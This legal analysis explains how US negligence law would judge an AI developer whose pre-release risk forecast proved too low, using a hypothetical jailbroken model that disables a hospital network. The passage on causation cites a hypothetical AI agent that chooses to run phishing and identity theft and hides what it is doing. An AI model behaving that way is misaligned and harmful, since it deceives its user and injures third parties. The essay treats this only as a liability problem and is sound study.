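# When AI Developers Underestimate Their Own Risks: What Negligence Law Says They Should Have Known

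## What does negligence law ask a developer to have foreseen?

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. In the United States it is part of tort law, the mostly judge-made state law under which an injured person can sue for compensation. It covers almost any activity that can hurt someone, including building and releasing an AI model. A defendant can be liable for a danger it didn't know about if a reasonable person in its position would have known. This matters to AI developers because many of them now estimate in writing, before releasing a model, how likely it is to do serious harm, and some of those estimates will turn out too low.

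In a hypothetical case, a company called Alder builds a general-purpose AI model. Before release, its safety team estimates a 0.1% chance that within a year someone will use the model to break into a hospital's computers and injure a patient. Alder's managers decide that this is low enough and release the model. Seven months later, an attacker gets past the model's safeguards and uses the model to shut down a hospital network. A patient in intensive care suffers brain damage before the staff notice that her monitor has gone dark. She sues Alder, arguing that it should have estimated the risk to be much higher.

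### What the patient has to prove

In *Purging Foreseeability* (2005), the torts scholar Cardi counted five elements of negligence in the vast majority of states, though some courts combine factual and proximate cause and count four. The plaintiff has to show that each element is more likely true than not.

| Element | What it means in the Alder case | Who usually decides |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Alder had a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards people like her | Judge |
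| Breach | Alder took less care than a reasonable developer would have | Jury |
| Factual cause | Without Alder's carelessness she would not have suffered the injury | Jury |
| Proximate cause | Her injury is closely enough connected to the risk that made Alder careless | Jury |
| Injury | She suffered a kind of harm for which courts award compensation | Jury |

Injury and factual cause have little to do with foresight, though failure to prove either can defeat a claim. No one can sue in negligence over risky conduct that hurts nobody. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) gives the example of a driver who runs a red light and hits nothing. He may get a ticket, but he is not liable in negligence. Brain damage counts as injury, but if the hospital had lost only revenue, many courts would dismiss its claim as one for pure economic loss. On factual cause, Alder would argue that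 the attacker could have done the same with a competitor's model, or that no extra safeguard would have stopped him. Some victims never get to argue causation. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that a person whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an AI system was involved.

### One word, three questions

A risk is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated that kind of risk before the harm occurred. Courts consider foreseeability when deciding duty, breach and proximate cause, but its meaning varies among them.

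Foreseeability is least controversial in deciding breach. The jury considers the conduct and the whole range of injuries it might have caused, regardless of what actually happened. Cardi imagines two friends who drink the same amount and pass out at the wheel on the way home. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers. They will pay very different damages, but they were equally negligent because each created the same foreseeable dangers. Alder's team put the chance of one harm, an injury to a hospital patient, at 0.1%. The jury would also consider that the model might have helped someone attack a bank, a water company or a school, because how much care Alder owed depended on all of those risks together.

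To decide proximate cause, the jury asks whether the particular injury came from the danger that made the conduct careless. Zipursky (2009) retells the standard example in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause*. A father hands his child a loaded gun, and she drops it on someone's foot. He was negligent because she might fire the gun, but he is not liable for the foot injury because an unloaded gun would have hurt the foot just as much. Zipursky points out that it was also foreseeable that she would drop the gun, so he thinks foreseeability and "scope of the risk" are overlapping but different tests.

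The patient has a strong case on this element because Alder's team predicted her injury in writing. Alder's better argument is that a criminal's act came between its conduct and the harm. According to van der Merwe and colleagues, courts increasingly let a third party's misuse cut off liability only if the defendant could not have foreseen it. Alder would find that hard to argue after forecasting the misuse in writing, whatever percentage it assigned. The forecast may therefore help Alder on breach, because a low number suggests that little care was needed, but hurt it on proximate cause, because it shows that someone had the attack in mind. Even so, some courts have refused on policy grounds to hold manufacturers liable for foreseeable misuse, most prominently in suits against gun makers. Juries initially decide proximate cause, but Cardi observes that appellate judges overrule them on it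 more readily than on breach.

### Who gets to decide at the duty stage

In a negligence lawsuit, the judge first decides whether the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty. If Alder owed the patient no duty, the case ends there, however careless the company was. In many states, the judge asks at this point whether harm to someone like her was foreseeable. The classic case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (New York, 1928), in which a railroad guard caused a package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a woman some distance away. Judge Cardozo, writing for the majority, held that the railroad owed her no duty because nobody could have foreseen danger to her. Judge Andrews argued in dissent that everyone owes a duty of care to the world at large and that foreseeability belongs under proximate cause.

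American courts never settled on one version of the duty question. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, cites a survey by Cardi in which state courts divided almost evenly among requiring foreseeability of the harm, of harm to the particular plaintiff, of the risk, or in some general sense. Most looked closely at the particular injury, and only a handful consistently asked about the broad category of danger. The choice of question could decide the patient's case. A judge may well find that Alder could not have foreseen this attacker getting past these safeguards at this hospital, but would find it hard to deny that releasing a capable model with weak safeguards creates a risk of cyberattacks. Abungu wants courts to ask the broader question about autonomous AI agents.

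Cardi objects that a judge who finds a risk unforeseeable at the duty stage has in effect decided that the defendant behaved reasonably, which is the jury's job. The judge has also skipped the usual condition for taking a question from a jury, which is that no reasonable jury could answer it the other way. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes influential summaries of the common law called Restatements, took the same view in its third Restatement of torts. Its drafters moved foreseeability from duty to breach, intending, according to Steenson (2023), to leave policy to the court and foreseeability to the jury.

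Some state courts have taken the same approach. In *Susan Gipson v Kasey*, Justice Bales wrote for the Arizona Supreme Court in 2007 that judges there may not consider foreseeability when they decide whether a duty exists. Justice Crooks (2009) took much the same position for Wisconsin in *Behrendt v. Gulf Underwriters Insurance*. Abungu adds New Mexico and Kentucky, but reports that the large majority of states have not followed. Malchow, however, argues in *Wisconsin’s Law of Negligence is Inherently Incompatible with the Restatement* that duty in Wisconsin still depends on whether harm to anyone was foreseeable.

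The change helps plaintiffs less than one might expect. The Wisconsin case concerned a tank that a factory worker had built as a side job, with his employer's permission. Others later modified it to hold compressed air, and years afterwards it exploded and injured a man. Crooks held that the employer owed a duty of care, but the employer still won because the risk was so hard to foresee that no reasonable jury could have found a breach.

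In Arizona, a duty must come from a special relationship or from public policy, a rule Chief Justice Timmer (2025) restated in *Perez v. Circle K*. In *Gipson*, a man gave oxycodone to a co-worker's girlfriend, and the co-worker took the pills from her and died. The policy that created a duty came from statutes against passing on prescription drugs. Alder's patient never dealt with Alder, so she would have to find a statute or some other source of policy in her favour. Arguing that the company should have foreseen the attack would not establish a duty.

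### Actual knowledge, constructive knowledge and the Hand formula

At the breach stage, the parties argue about what Alder knew and what it should have known. Actual knowledge is what the defendant was aware of. Constructive knowledge is what the defendant should have known because reasonable care or inquiry would have revealed it. In *Perez*, a shopper tripped over a case of bottled water on the floor of a convenience store. To prove breach, Timmer explained, a customer must show that the store created the hazard, had actual knowledge or notice of it, or should have discovered and fixed it before the fall. The last of these is constructive knowledge, and a shopkeeper who never checks the aisles can't avoid it by saying he didn't see the hazard.

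A developer that misses a risk because it never ran the obvious test may still be negligent. Zipursky reads the Third Restatement to require only that a reasonable person would have foreseen the risk, not that anyone actually did. He also points to a comment by its drafters that reasonable care sometimes includes taking steps to find out how probable an injury is. On that view, a developer's forecast can be careless, separately from its decision to release.

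Knowing of a risk does not settle how much to do about it. In 1947 the federal appeals judge Learned Hand reduced that question to a formula, in *United States v. Carroll Towing*. Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

B < PL

where B is the burden, or cost, of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm and L is the size of the loss. Juries rarely do the arithmetic, but the third Restatement contains the same comparison in words, with one important addition. Its drafters wrote of the "foreseeable likelihood" and "foreseeable severity" of harm. Zipursky draws out the consequence: there may be a correct answer, visible in hindsight, to how much precaution the risk justified, and that answer is not the one a jury is after. The jury takes the standpoint of a reasonable person at the time.

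P could therefore mean the probability Alder's team wrote down, the true probability (if anybody could ever learn it), or the probability a reasonable developer would have estimated with reasonable effort. The formula uses only the last of these. In court, Alder's 0.1% is evidence of what that estimate might have been.

Choi describes an objective standard, under which developers cannot excuse themselves by pleading ignorance of a commonly used technique or by pointing out that the whole industry was equally lax. He does not expect the reasonable developer to use cutting-edge research that is not yet established in practice. He also doubts that one standard of reasonableness can work while practices are changing so fast, and suggests that the rule for doctors and lawyers may fit better. Under that rule, professionals are liable only for departing from an established custom of their field,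 and that custom can belong to a minority school of thought. If courts adopted this rule, Alder could defend a low forecast by showing that a recognised group of developers forecasts in the same way, which would be much easier than showing that the method was reasonable.

### Other claims the patient could bring

Her lawyers would probably plead more than negligence, and Alder's forecast matters more to some of the alternatives than to others.

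Recklessness is more serious than negligence. A reckless defendant knows of a serious risk, or knows facts that make it obvious, and goes ahead even though the burden of taking a precaution would have been slight compared with the danger. It is not enough that the defendant should have known of the risk, so a sincere belief in the 0.1% is a much stronger answer to a claim of recklessness than to one of negligence. A finding of recklessness can also allow punitive damages, which go beyond compensation. Gross negligence falls between negligence and recklessness, and Choi defines it as the failure to use even slight care.

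Under strict liability, Alder would have to pay even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Courts apply strict liability to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in populated areas. Van der Merwe and colleagues think that releasing the most capable AI systems could conceivably qualify, but they expect resistance because judges seldom add to the list and typically decline to apply the rule to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left the manufacturer's control. Foresight plays a small part, because the third Restatement limits the category to activities with a foreseeable and highly significant risk that reasonable care cannot remove. Once a court has put an activity in that category, the quality of the defendant's forecast hardly matters.

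Product liability depends first on whether an AI model is a product. In 2024 van der Merwe and colleagues found that the most common answer for software was no, unless it formed part of a physical product. Two years later Abungu found courts and policymakers increasingly open to answering yes. If a model is a product, the patient could allege a design defect. In many states she would have to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, which is close to a negligence test. Other states ask whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and there what the maker could have predicted matters much less. She could also allege a failure to warn. Most courts limit that claim to dangers the maker knew of or could have discovered by the time of sale, so what was knowable matters about as much as it does in negligence.

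Scholars disagree about which of these regimes should play the main role for AI. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it is flexible enough for models that people use for almost everything and takes better account of the benefits a risky activity brings to outsiders. He would add a rule from product liability that would let a plaintiff reach the jury without further evidence of breach when a model does something closely analogous to a crime, or plainly fails to perform as safely as people may legitimately expect. Some plaintiffs would then not have to show what the developer should have predicted. In *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), Abraham and Sharkey would use different regimes for different applications and harms. The American Law Institute's project *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, which its council approved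 in October 2024, is meant to draw principles from existing tort doctrine.

### Where developers write their risks down

A risk forecast is a developer's judgement, recorded before or during release, of how likely and severe a harm is. It may be a percentage, as at Alder, or just the word "low" in a table. It is usually based on several other documents, and a plaintiff's lawyers would ask for all of them.

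A safety framework is a developer's policy stating which risk levels trigger which safeguards. Alder's might require filters against cyberattack requests on any model the company sells that can break into a defended network without human help. Staff check whether a model has this ability by running evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They might have it attack a simulated hospital network fifty times and count the break-ins.

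A red-team report records how testers tried to make a model behave harmfully and what happened. Testers look for failures where they suspect them, so one success proves that an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how often real attackers will succeed. Estimating that frequency from red-team results is one way an honest forecast can go wrong.

Developers publish selected parts of this material in a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Outsiders can read the card on the day of release, but they may see the full red-team report only if a court orders the company to hand it over.

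Monitoring thresholds are levels of some warning sign in live use, say a hundred blocked requests for hospital-intrusion code in a week, at which staff must investigate, restrict the model or withdraw it. They matter legally because what a developer knows, or should know, can change after release. Seven months passed between Alder's release and the attack. If a threshold was crossed in the third month and nobody investigated, the patient has a case based on that failure, even if the original 0.1% estimate was entirely reasonable.

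Each of these documents can help either side. Van der Merwe and colleagues count capability evaluations and safeguards against misuse among the precautions a careful developer takes, and taking them lowers its exposure to liability. But the same documents also show what the developer knew. In *Metcalf, et al. v. Montecito, et al*, a 2025 Arizona Court of Appeals case about motorized scooters in crowded lobbies, the plaintiff argued that the property owner's written policy on motorized carts showed actual knowledge of the danger. Alder's patient would make the same argument about Alder's safety framework.

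## Does a sincere but too-low forecast excuse the developer?

Even if Alder's safety team honestly believed that the chance of a hospital attack was 0.1%, the company can still be liable for negligence if a reasonable developer would have estimated a higher risk and done more about it. The rule comes from the English case *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), and American courts follow it.

### Honest judgement is no defence

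Menlove stacked hay near the edge of his land in Shropshire, close to two cottages that Vaughan owned. Badly stacked hay can ferment, heat up and catch fire by itself. People disagreed about how likely this stack was to burn, but Menlove heard repeated warnings over five weeks. When someone advised him to take the stack down, he said "he would chance it". He cut a chimney through the hay as a precaution. The stack caught fire, perhaps because of the chimney, and the flames destroyed the cottages.

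The trial judge told the jury to measure Menlove against a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyer asked for a new trial. He argued that the jury should have considered only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his judgement, since nobody should be liable for the misfortune of not being very intelligent. He also pointed out that judges had recently abandoned the prudent-man test for people who accepted bills of exchange.

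Chief Justice Tindal refused to base the standard on individual judgement. He wrote that such judgement is "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", so a standard based on it would be no standard at all. He added that juries had always managed to apply the prudent-man test, even if it sounded vague.

Menlove is a poor example of an honest mistake. His stock was insured, and one of the judges inferred that he had the insurance in mind when he decided to chance it. Another thought the only reason to disturb the verdict would be to increase the damages. But Tindal's reasoning would apply equally to a farmer who had thought hard about his hay and sincerely concluded that it was safe.

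### What an expert has to find out

The prudent man standard of 1837 is more demanding when the defendant is a specialist. Choi expects courts to hold everyone who builds AI models, from unpaid hobbyists to paid experts, to the same standard, and suggests it might require the equivalent of a doctorate in machine learning. For someone who cleans training data, the standard might be only that of a high school or college graduate.

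Section 12 of the third Restatement adds that a defendant's above-average skills or knowledge are among the circumstances the jury should consider. For adults, differences in skill or knowledge can ordinarily only raise the standard of care. A developer therefore gets no allowance for inexperienced staff, but it has to use any knowledge its competitors lack. If Alder's researchers had found in unpublished experiments that its safeguards failed one time in five, a reasonable forecast would have had to account for that failure rate, even though no outsider could have known it.

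Judge Wisdom held manufacturers to a stricter standard in *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973), a federal appeal under Texas law. Clarence Borel had installed asbestos insulation from 1936 until 1969, when lung disease disabled him. The manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. Wisdom replied that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert. At a minimum, it must keep up with the science, and courts presume that it knows what the science has shown. It must also test its own product as thoroughly as the danger warrants, and may not just rely on others to report its dangers. None of these manufacturers had tested how its insulation affected the people who installed it.

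The companies had one reassuring piece of evidence. In 1945 researchers examined insulation workers in Navy shipyards, found only three cases of asbestosis, and called the work relatively safe. But 95% of the men had worked in the trade for less than ten years, and doctors usually can't diagnose the disease until ten to twenty years after the first exposure. When another team examined 1,522 members of an insulation workers' union in 1965, it found signs of asbestosis in almost half of them, and in over 90% of those with more than forty years' experience. The 1945 researchers had cautioned that steady work in heavy dust would produce many more cases, and Judge Wisdom counted that caution against the companies.

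An AI developer could make the same mistake by giving its testers two days to break a model's safeguards and then treating their failure as evidence that attackers with months to try will also fail. Even if the test is honest, a developer with an expert's knowledge should see that it is weak evidence of what attackers could do in that time.

Borel's widow won on strict liability. Her negligence claim failed because the jury found that Borel had been careless about his own safety, even though it also found most of the companies negligent. Wisdom's account of what a manufacturer must know applies to both claims, because he treated the two standards as essentially similar in failure-to-warn cases.

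He also quoted with approval a decision about a polio vaccine that gave polio to about one person in a million. The court rejected the maker's argument that such a small risk was not worth mentioning, because people were entitled to weigh even a tiny risk of death or serious disability for themselves. Alder's patient never chose to use the model, so the reasoning does not cover her directly. But it does mean that a forecast low enough to justify selling a product may not justify keeping quiet about the risk.

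### When the whole industry is too optimistic

Alder might say that every leading developer forecasts the same way. Learned Hand dealt with a similar argument in the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), fifteen years before he wrote his formula. In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges from Norfolk to New York. The weather looked fair when they passed the Delaware Breakwater, where they could have sheltered. A gale rose the next day, and each tug lost a barge off the New Jersey coast. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of strengthening winds, but neither master heard it because their radios were not working. The radios belonged to the masters themselves, and only one company on the coast supplied its tugs with them.

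Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually common care. He denied that the two are the same, because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and courts have the last word on what is required. Later courts have often quoted that passage in negligence cases, although Hand did not strictly need it to decide *The T.J. Hooper*. The issue in that case was whether the tugs were seaworthy, and he had no settled custom to overrule, since some tugs had radios and others did not. He wrote that in that situation the court could at least say that those who thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack".

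The decision helps Alder's patient because the missing precaution was a way of getting information. The masters had judged the sky sensibly enough, but their employer was at fault for sending them out without a way to learn that the sky was misleading. If every AI developer skips an inexpensive test that would reveal a serious weakness, a court can still find all of them careless. If one developer does run the test, the patient's lawyers have a much easier argument.

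The broadcast that the masters missed predicted only "fresh to strong" winds, but the gale blew at forty to fifty miles an hour for over five hours and reached fifty-six. Hand still concluded that a prudent master who heard the forecast would have gone into harbour. A reasonable forecast can therefore matter in court even if it is inaccurate, as long as it would have been high enough to change what the defendant did.

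### Working the Hand formula

Hand's formula shows how high the probability of harm must be before a developer is required to take a precaution. Suppose Alder could have bought a $2 million filter that would have stopped attacks like the one on the hospital, and that such an attack would do $500 million of harm in total. B is then $2 million and L is $500 million, so whether Alder should have bought the filter depends on P, the probability of such an attack.

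| Probability of an attack | Expected loss (P × L) | Is the $2 million filter required? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (Alder's forecast) | $0.5 million | No |
| 0.4% | $2 million | Break-even |
| 1% (a reasonable forecast) | $5 million | Yes |

The break-even probability is B divided by L, which is 2/500, or 0.4%. The jury uses the reasonable estimate of the risk, which is above 0.4%, so Alder should have bought the filter, even though its own estimate was low enough to justify saving the money.

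The formula should use a reasonable forecast for P, partly for the reason Tindal gave. If it used each defendant's own P, two companies could release identical models with identical safeguards and only the less optimistic one would be liable. Companies would also have a reason to employ optimistic forecasters, since lower estimates would reduce the care they owed to other people. Using the true probability would be no better, because a developer can't act on a number that nobody could have known at the time. It is fair to hold Alder to a reasonable forecast because that is the best it could have been expected to produce.

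In this example, Alder's forecast could have been up to four times too low without changing the answer, but that margin depends on the cost of the precaution. If the filter had cost $300,000, the break-even probability would have been 0.06%, and leaving it out would have been negligent even on Alder's own forecast. A low forecast is therefore a much weaker excuse for skipping a cheap safeguard than for skipping an expensive one.

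Few safeguards stop every attack, so most developers have to choose how far to go. They then have to compare the extra cost of each step with the extra harm it would prevent. Ramakrishnan gives figures for a developer facing a possible $200 billion catastrophe, with a 2% risk if it does nothing. He uses them to make a point about insolvency, but they also show the effect of a biased forecast. In the last column, the developer's estimate of every probability is ten times too low.

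| Safety programme | Total cost | Risk that remains | Extra cost of this step | Expected loss it prevents | The same on a forecast ten times too low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | $2 billion | $200 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $40 million | $1 billion | $100 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $150 million | $800 million | $80 million |

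On the correct figures, each step prevents far more expected harm than it costs, so a reasonable developer would adopt the comprehensive programme. The over-optimistic developer would make the same choices up to the advanced programme, but would then refuse to spend another $150 million to prevent what it believed was $80 million of expected harm. Even a tenfold error can leave most of a developer's safety decisions unchanged, so a plaintiff has to identify the decision it changed.

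### Whether a careful forecast would have changed anything

Suppose first that Alder was careful. Its staff ran the tests a competent developer would run, looked at how attackers had used earlier models, asked outsiders to check their reasoning, and arrived at 0.1%. Evidence found after the attack suggests the risk was really 1%. Alder was still not negligent, because the reasonable forecast at the time was 0.1%, and at that probability the formula did not call for the filter. The patient's injury shows that the forecast may have been wrong, but careful forecasters are sometimes wrong, and one bad outcome is usually not enough to distinguish bias from bad luck.

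Now suppose that Alder's managers sent back every estimate above 0.2% for "further review" and accepted every estimate below it without question. A careful process would have produced an estimate of 1%. At 1%, a reasonable developer would have bought the filter, and the filter would have stopped the attacker. The patient should win in this case, because the biased process led Alder to go without the filter, and she was injured as a result.

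Finally, suppose that the managers behaved just as badly but that a careful forecast would have been 0.3%. The expected loss would then be $1.5 million, still less than the filter would cost. A careful Alder would have released the same model with the same safeguards, and the attacker would have done the same harm. The patient can prove that the forecasting was careless but not that it injured her, so her claim fails on factual cause. If she argues instead that leaving out the filter was careless, she fails earlier, at breach, because the formula did not require the filter. Internal messages about rejected estimates might look terrible to a jury, but they would not be legally enough to make Alder liable.

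Alder might try the same argument when the careful figure is 1%, claiming that its managers would have ignored that figure and released the model anyway. This should fail because, in *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords, then the highest court in the United Kingdom, said that a defendant cannot escape liability by proving that it would have gone on to commit another breach. Alder can rely on its managers' likely reaction only if that reaction would have been reasonable.

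### Proving the causal link

Even if a careful forecast would have been 1%, the patient must prove both that Alder would have responded to that figure by adding the filter and that the filter would have stopped this attacker. If a jury thought each of these was 70% likely and independent of the other, the chance of both would be 49%, just short of more likely than not. Juries seldom multiply probabilities this way, but the example shows how quickly a conclusion becomes less likely when it depends on several reasonable inferences.

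An imperfect safeguard creates a similar problem. Suppose the filter would have cost $500,000 and stopped only 40% of attacks. At a 1% risk, it would have prevented $2 million of expected loss, so leaving it out was clearly negligent. But there is only a 40% chance that it would have helped any particular victim. If that probability alone decided each case, every victim would lose, and the developer would never pay damages for leaving out a worthwhile precaution.

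The law professor Gabriel Weil thinks difficulties like these will defeat many claims. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) describes an AI agent that a user tells to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it hides what it is doing. Its victims would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer failed to take and that would have prevented the theft, "which may not be possible". Ramakrishnan reports Weil's related argument that proving a developer skipped a test is not enough. The plaintiff must also prove that the results would have led the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard that worked, and AI models are so opaque that this connection may be hard to trace. Weil concludes that developers should be strictly liable for such harms.

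Ramakrishnan replies that courts have relaxed the rules of proof for this problem before. His first example is the heeding presumption. When a company fails to warn of a danger, the victim often has no good way to prove that she would have obeyed a warning she never saw, so courts in many states let her reach the jury on fairly weak evidence that she would have. Borel was unusual because he addressed the point directly, testifying before he died that if he had known how dangerous the dust was, he "would have gotten out of it".

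Ramakrishnan's second example is *Zuchowicz v. United States* (Calabresi, 1998), which concerned a woman who died after a naval hospital prescribed her twice the maximum authorised dose of the drug Danocrine. She took that dose for a month and the maximum dose for about two months more. Roughly four months after she stopped, doctors diagnosed a rare and fatal lung disease. The government admitted that its staff had been negligent, but her family still had to show that the overdose had caused the disease and that the permitted dose would not have done so anyway.

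Calabresi upheld an award of just over $1 million. If an act is negligent because it increases the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happens, a judge or jury may infer that the negligence caused it. The defendant can still offer evidence that it did not. Abraham (2013), in *Self-Proving Causation*, called the decision the most salient and provocative of its kind. Ramakrishnan accepts that its wording may especially favour plaintiffs, but argues that many courts do something similar less openly. In one case, for example, a sailor was last seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing, and his captain did not turn back to look for him. A federal appeals court still ordered full damages in 1962. Juries also tend to decide breach and causation in a single verdict, so strong evidence of carelessness helps the plaintiff on both.

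Ramakrishnan has the stronger argument where the missing precaution was a safeguard. Leaving out a filter against cyberattacks increases the chance of a cyberattack, and that is the harm that occurred. *Zuchowicz* fits that situation fairly well, though it applied Connecticut law and other states need not follow it.

The reasoning used for overdoses fits a careless forecast less well, because an overdose acts directly on the patient's body, while a forecast can hurt someone only through a decision that managers make after reading it. The heeding presumption is a closer match, because it concerns what a person would have done with better information. But courts developed it for people whom a company had failed to warn, and using it to presume that the company's own managers would have heeded a better forecast would be a new step.

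Alder's patient may not need the new step if the company's documents show what it would have done with a higher forecast. Suppose that Alder's safety framework required the filter whenever the estimated risk of a hospital attack exceeded 0.5%. The patient could use that policy to show that Alder would have used the filter if it had forecast 1%. She could also question the managers under oath. In *The T.J. Hooper*, one of the masters admitted under questioning that he would have gone into harbour if he had heard the forecast. Hand gave less weight to the same admission from the other master, because the question put to him had described the forecast as a "storm warning". Hand was more impressed that four other masters, who had heard a forecast or followed those who had, took their tows to shelter that day. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be a competitor that saw similar test results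 and delayed its release.

None of this helps a plaintiff if the careful forecast would have been 0.3%. Relaxed rules of proof help plaintiffs with weak evidence, but the defendant can still rebut the inference. Alder could do that by showing that a careful developer would have made the same decision.

### Arguing that the model should never have been released

A patient who can't identify a filter that would have worked could argue that Alder should not have released the model at all. Causation is then simpler to prove, because the attacker couldn't have used an unreleased model against the hospital. Alder could still respond that the attacker would have used another developer's model.

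Weil doubts that courts will consider whether an AI company should have built its system in the first place. He expects them to ask whether it used well-established safety techniques. When a driver in an SUV runs someone over, he notes, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough.

Ramakrishnan disagrees. He cites a 2014 decision in which Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to take. He also quotes Lord Reid's remark in a 1951 English case that people should not play cricket on a ground at all if they cannot do so without creating a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan acknowledges that courts sometimes dismiss claims that an activity was too dangerous to carry on at all, without sending them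 to a jury, but he thinks they do so mainly where social custom accepts the risk, as with driving. No such custom covers the release of a model that might do serious harm in ways its developer can't predict.

Even if Ramakrishnan is right, the argument requires a much larger forecasting error, because the cost of the precaution is now everything that the model's users and its maker would have gained from the release, rather than the price of a filter. If withholding the model would have cost $50 million, the break-even probability in Alder's case would rise from 0.4% to 10%. Alder's 0.1% forecast would then have to be a hundred times too low, unless the patient could add other foreseeable harms to the hospital attack.

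### The defence that no reasonable probability exists

Alder's best defence is that nobody can say what the reasonable forecast was. Farmers had centuries of experience with haystacks when Menlove's caught fire, but there is no comparable record for a new AI model. Choi points out that the main US government framework for managing AI risk, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, acknowledges a "lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". Weil writes that some researchers see advanced AI as an imminent threat to human existence, while others think such fears are overblown. This disagreement helps Alder because the patient has the burden of proof, and will lose if the jury can't tell whether a reasonable estimate was above or below 0.4%.

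Menlove's lawyer similarly complained that the care of a prudent man was too uncertain to serve as a standard, and the record in his case was also full of conflicting opinions about the probability of fire, but Menlove still lost. The patient doesn't need the jury to agree on a number, only on which side of the break-even point it lies. If her experts' and Alder's estimates range from 0.5% to 5%, they differ by a factor of ten, but even the lowest is high enough to show that Alder should have bought the filter.

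The defence is stronger when the range crosses the line. Say that some careful forecasters would have put the risk at 0.05% and others at 3%. Alder can't just choose the group it prefers. A company that doesn't know which group is right should give some weight to each, and the formula lets it do so by averaging. If Alder gave the pessimists only a one-in-eight chance of being right, its estimate would be

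(1/8 × 3%) + (7/8 × 0.05%) ≈ 0.42%

which is just above the break-even point. When the possible loss is large and the safeguard is fairly cheap, honest uncertainty tends to favour the safeguard. A jury might not follow the arithmetic, but an expert witness could put the idea to it in plain words: a sensible company takes a serious warning into account even if it thinks the warning is probably wrong.

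Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, argues that every policy for reducing AI risk depends on an estimate of that risk, and that a jury is better placed to make one than a regulator because it has seen how the system failed. He was writing about setting punitive damages for catastrophes that nearly happened. The argument does not transfer well to breach, which jurors are supposed to judge without hindsight. Knowing how the system failed invites hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened.

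A more promising reply is that a court can often tell whether a forecast was careless without knowing the right figure. The asbestos companies said the danger could not have been known before 1968, but it counted against them that they had never tried to find out. If Alder could have learned from a $50,000 test whether the risk was nearer 0.05% or 3%, it is partly responsible for the lack of an agreed figure. The patient would still have to show what the test would probably have found, which brings back the problem of causation. But a jury may have little sympathy for a company that blames her for lacking evidence it could have gathered.

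The defence should succeed if Alder did the testing a careful developer would do, took the higher estimates seriously, and still reached a figure that other careful forecasters shared. It would succeed more often under Choi's suggested rule of professional custom. But that rule is hard to reconcile with *The T.J. Hooper*, and Choi himself expects even a customary standard to catch practices so plainly unacceptable that no expert needs to say so. Sending back only the estimates that the managers found too high would probably be such a practice.

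## How can a court tell a biased forecast from an unlucky one?

A biased forecast comes from a process that errs systematically in one direction, which for an AI developer usually means underestimating risk. Alder's managers sent back every estimate above 0.2% and accepted the rest without question, and that process would have been biased even if the attack on the hospital had never happened. An unlucky forecast comes from a sound process, as when a careful team correctly puts a risk at one in a thousand and the harm happens anyway.

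A court can't tell a biased forecast from an unlucky one by a single bad outcome, partly because only the forecasts that end in harm reach a court. Suppose Alder correctly rated forty independent risks at 1% each. The chance that at least one of the forty harms occurs is 1 − 0.99^40, or about 33%. A plaintiff could then point to a harm that Alder had called very unlikely, even though Alder's rating was correct.

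### Testing forty forecasts together

Evidence of bias is much stronger when it comes from many forecasts made in the same way. Statisticians call forecasts calibrated if events rated at 1% happen about 1% of the time, events rated at 10% about 10% of the time, and so on. Forty risks rated at 1% should produce 0.4 harms on average, which usually means none and sometimes one. If four occurred, a statistician would ask how often correct ratings would lead to a result at least that bad:

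P(4 or more) = 1 − [P(0) + P(1) + P(2) + P(3)]

where P(k) = C(40, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(40 − k)

and C(40, k) is the number of ways to pick k risks out of forty. The four terms in the bracket are 66.9%, 27.0%, 5.3% and 0.7%. That leaves about 0.07%, or one chance in 1,500. The last column of the table gives the same chances for a developer whose ratings are all ten times too low.

| Harms that occur, out of 40 rated at 1% | Chance if the true risks are 1% | Chance if the true risks are 10% |
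|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 33% | 99% |
| At least 2 | 6% | 92% |
| At least 3 | 0.7% | 78% |
| At least 4 | 0.07% | 58% |

The same arithmetic can help a developer. The chance of exactly one harm is 27% if the ratings are right and about 7% if they are ten times too low, so a record with a single harm is some evidence against a bias that large. A jury that heard only about the hospital would not have this evidence.

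The 0.07% figure depends heavily on the risks being independent. If the forty risks are instead ten groups of four, and the harms in each group happen together or not at all, then correct ratings would lead to four or more harms almost 10% of the time. Harms from AI models could easily cluster like this, because one published jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards) might enable attacks on hospitals, banks, schools and water companies in the same week. Even if the risks are independent, 0.07% is the chance that an unbiased Alder would have seen four or more harms, not the chance that Alder was unbiased. Lawyers call confusing the two the prosecutor's fallacy.

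Even a result as extreme as four out of forty would prove only that the forecasts were biased. Under the objective standard, the patient must also show that reasonable care would have revealed the bias.

### What can stand in for a track record

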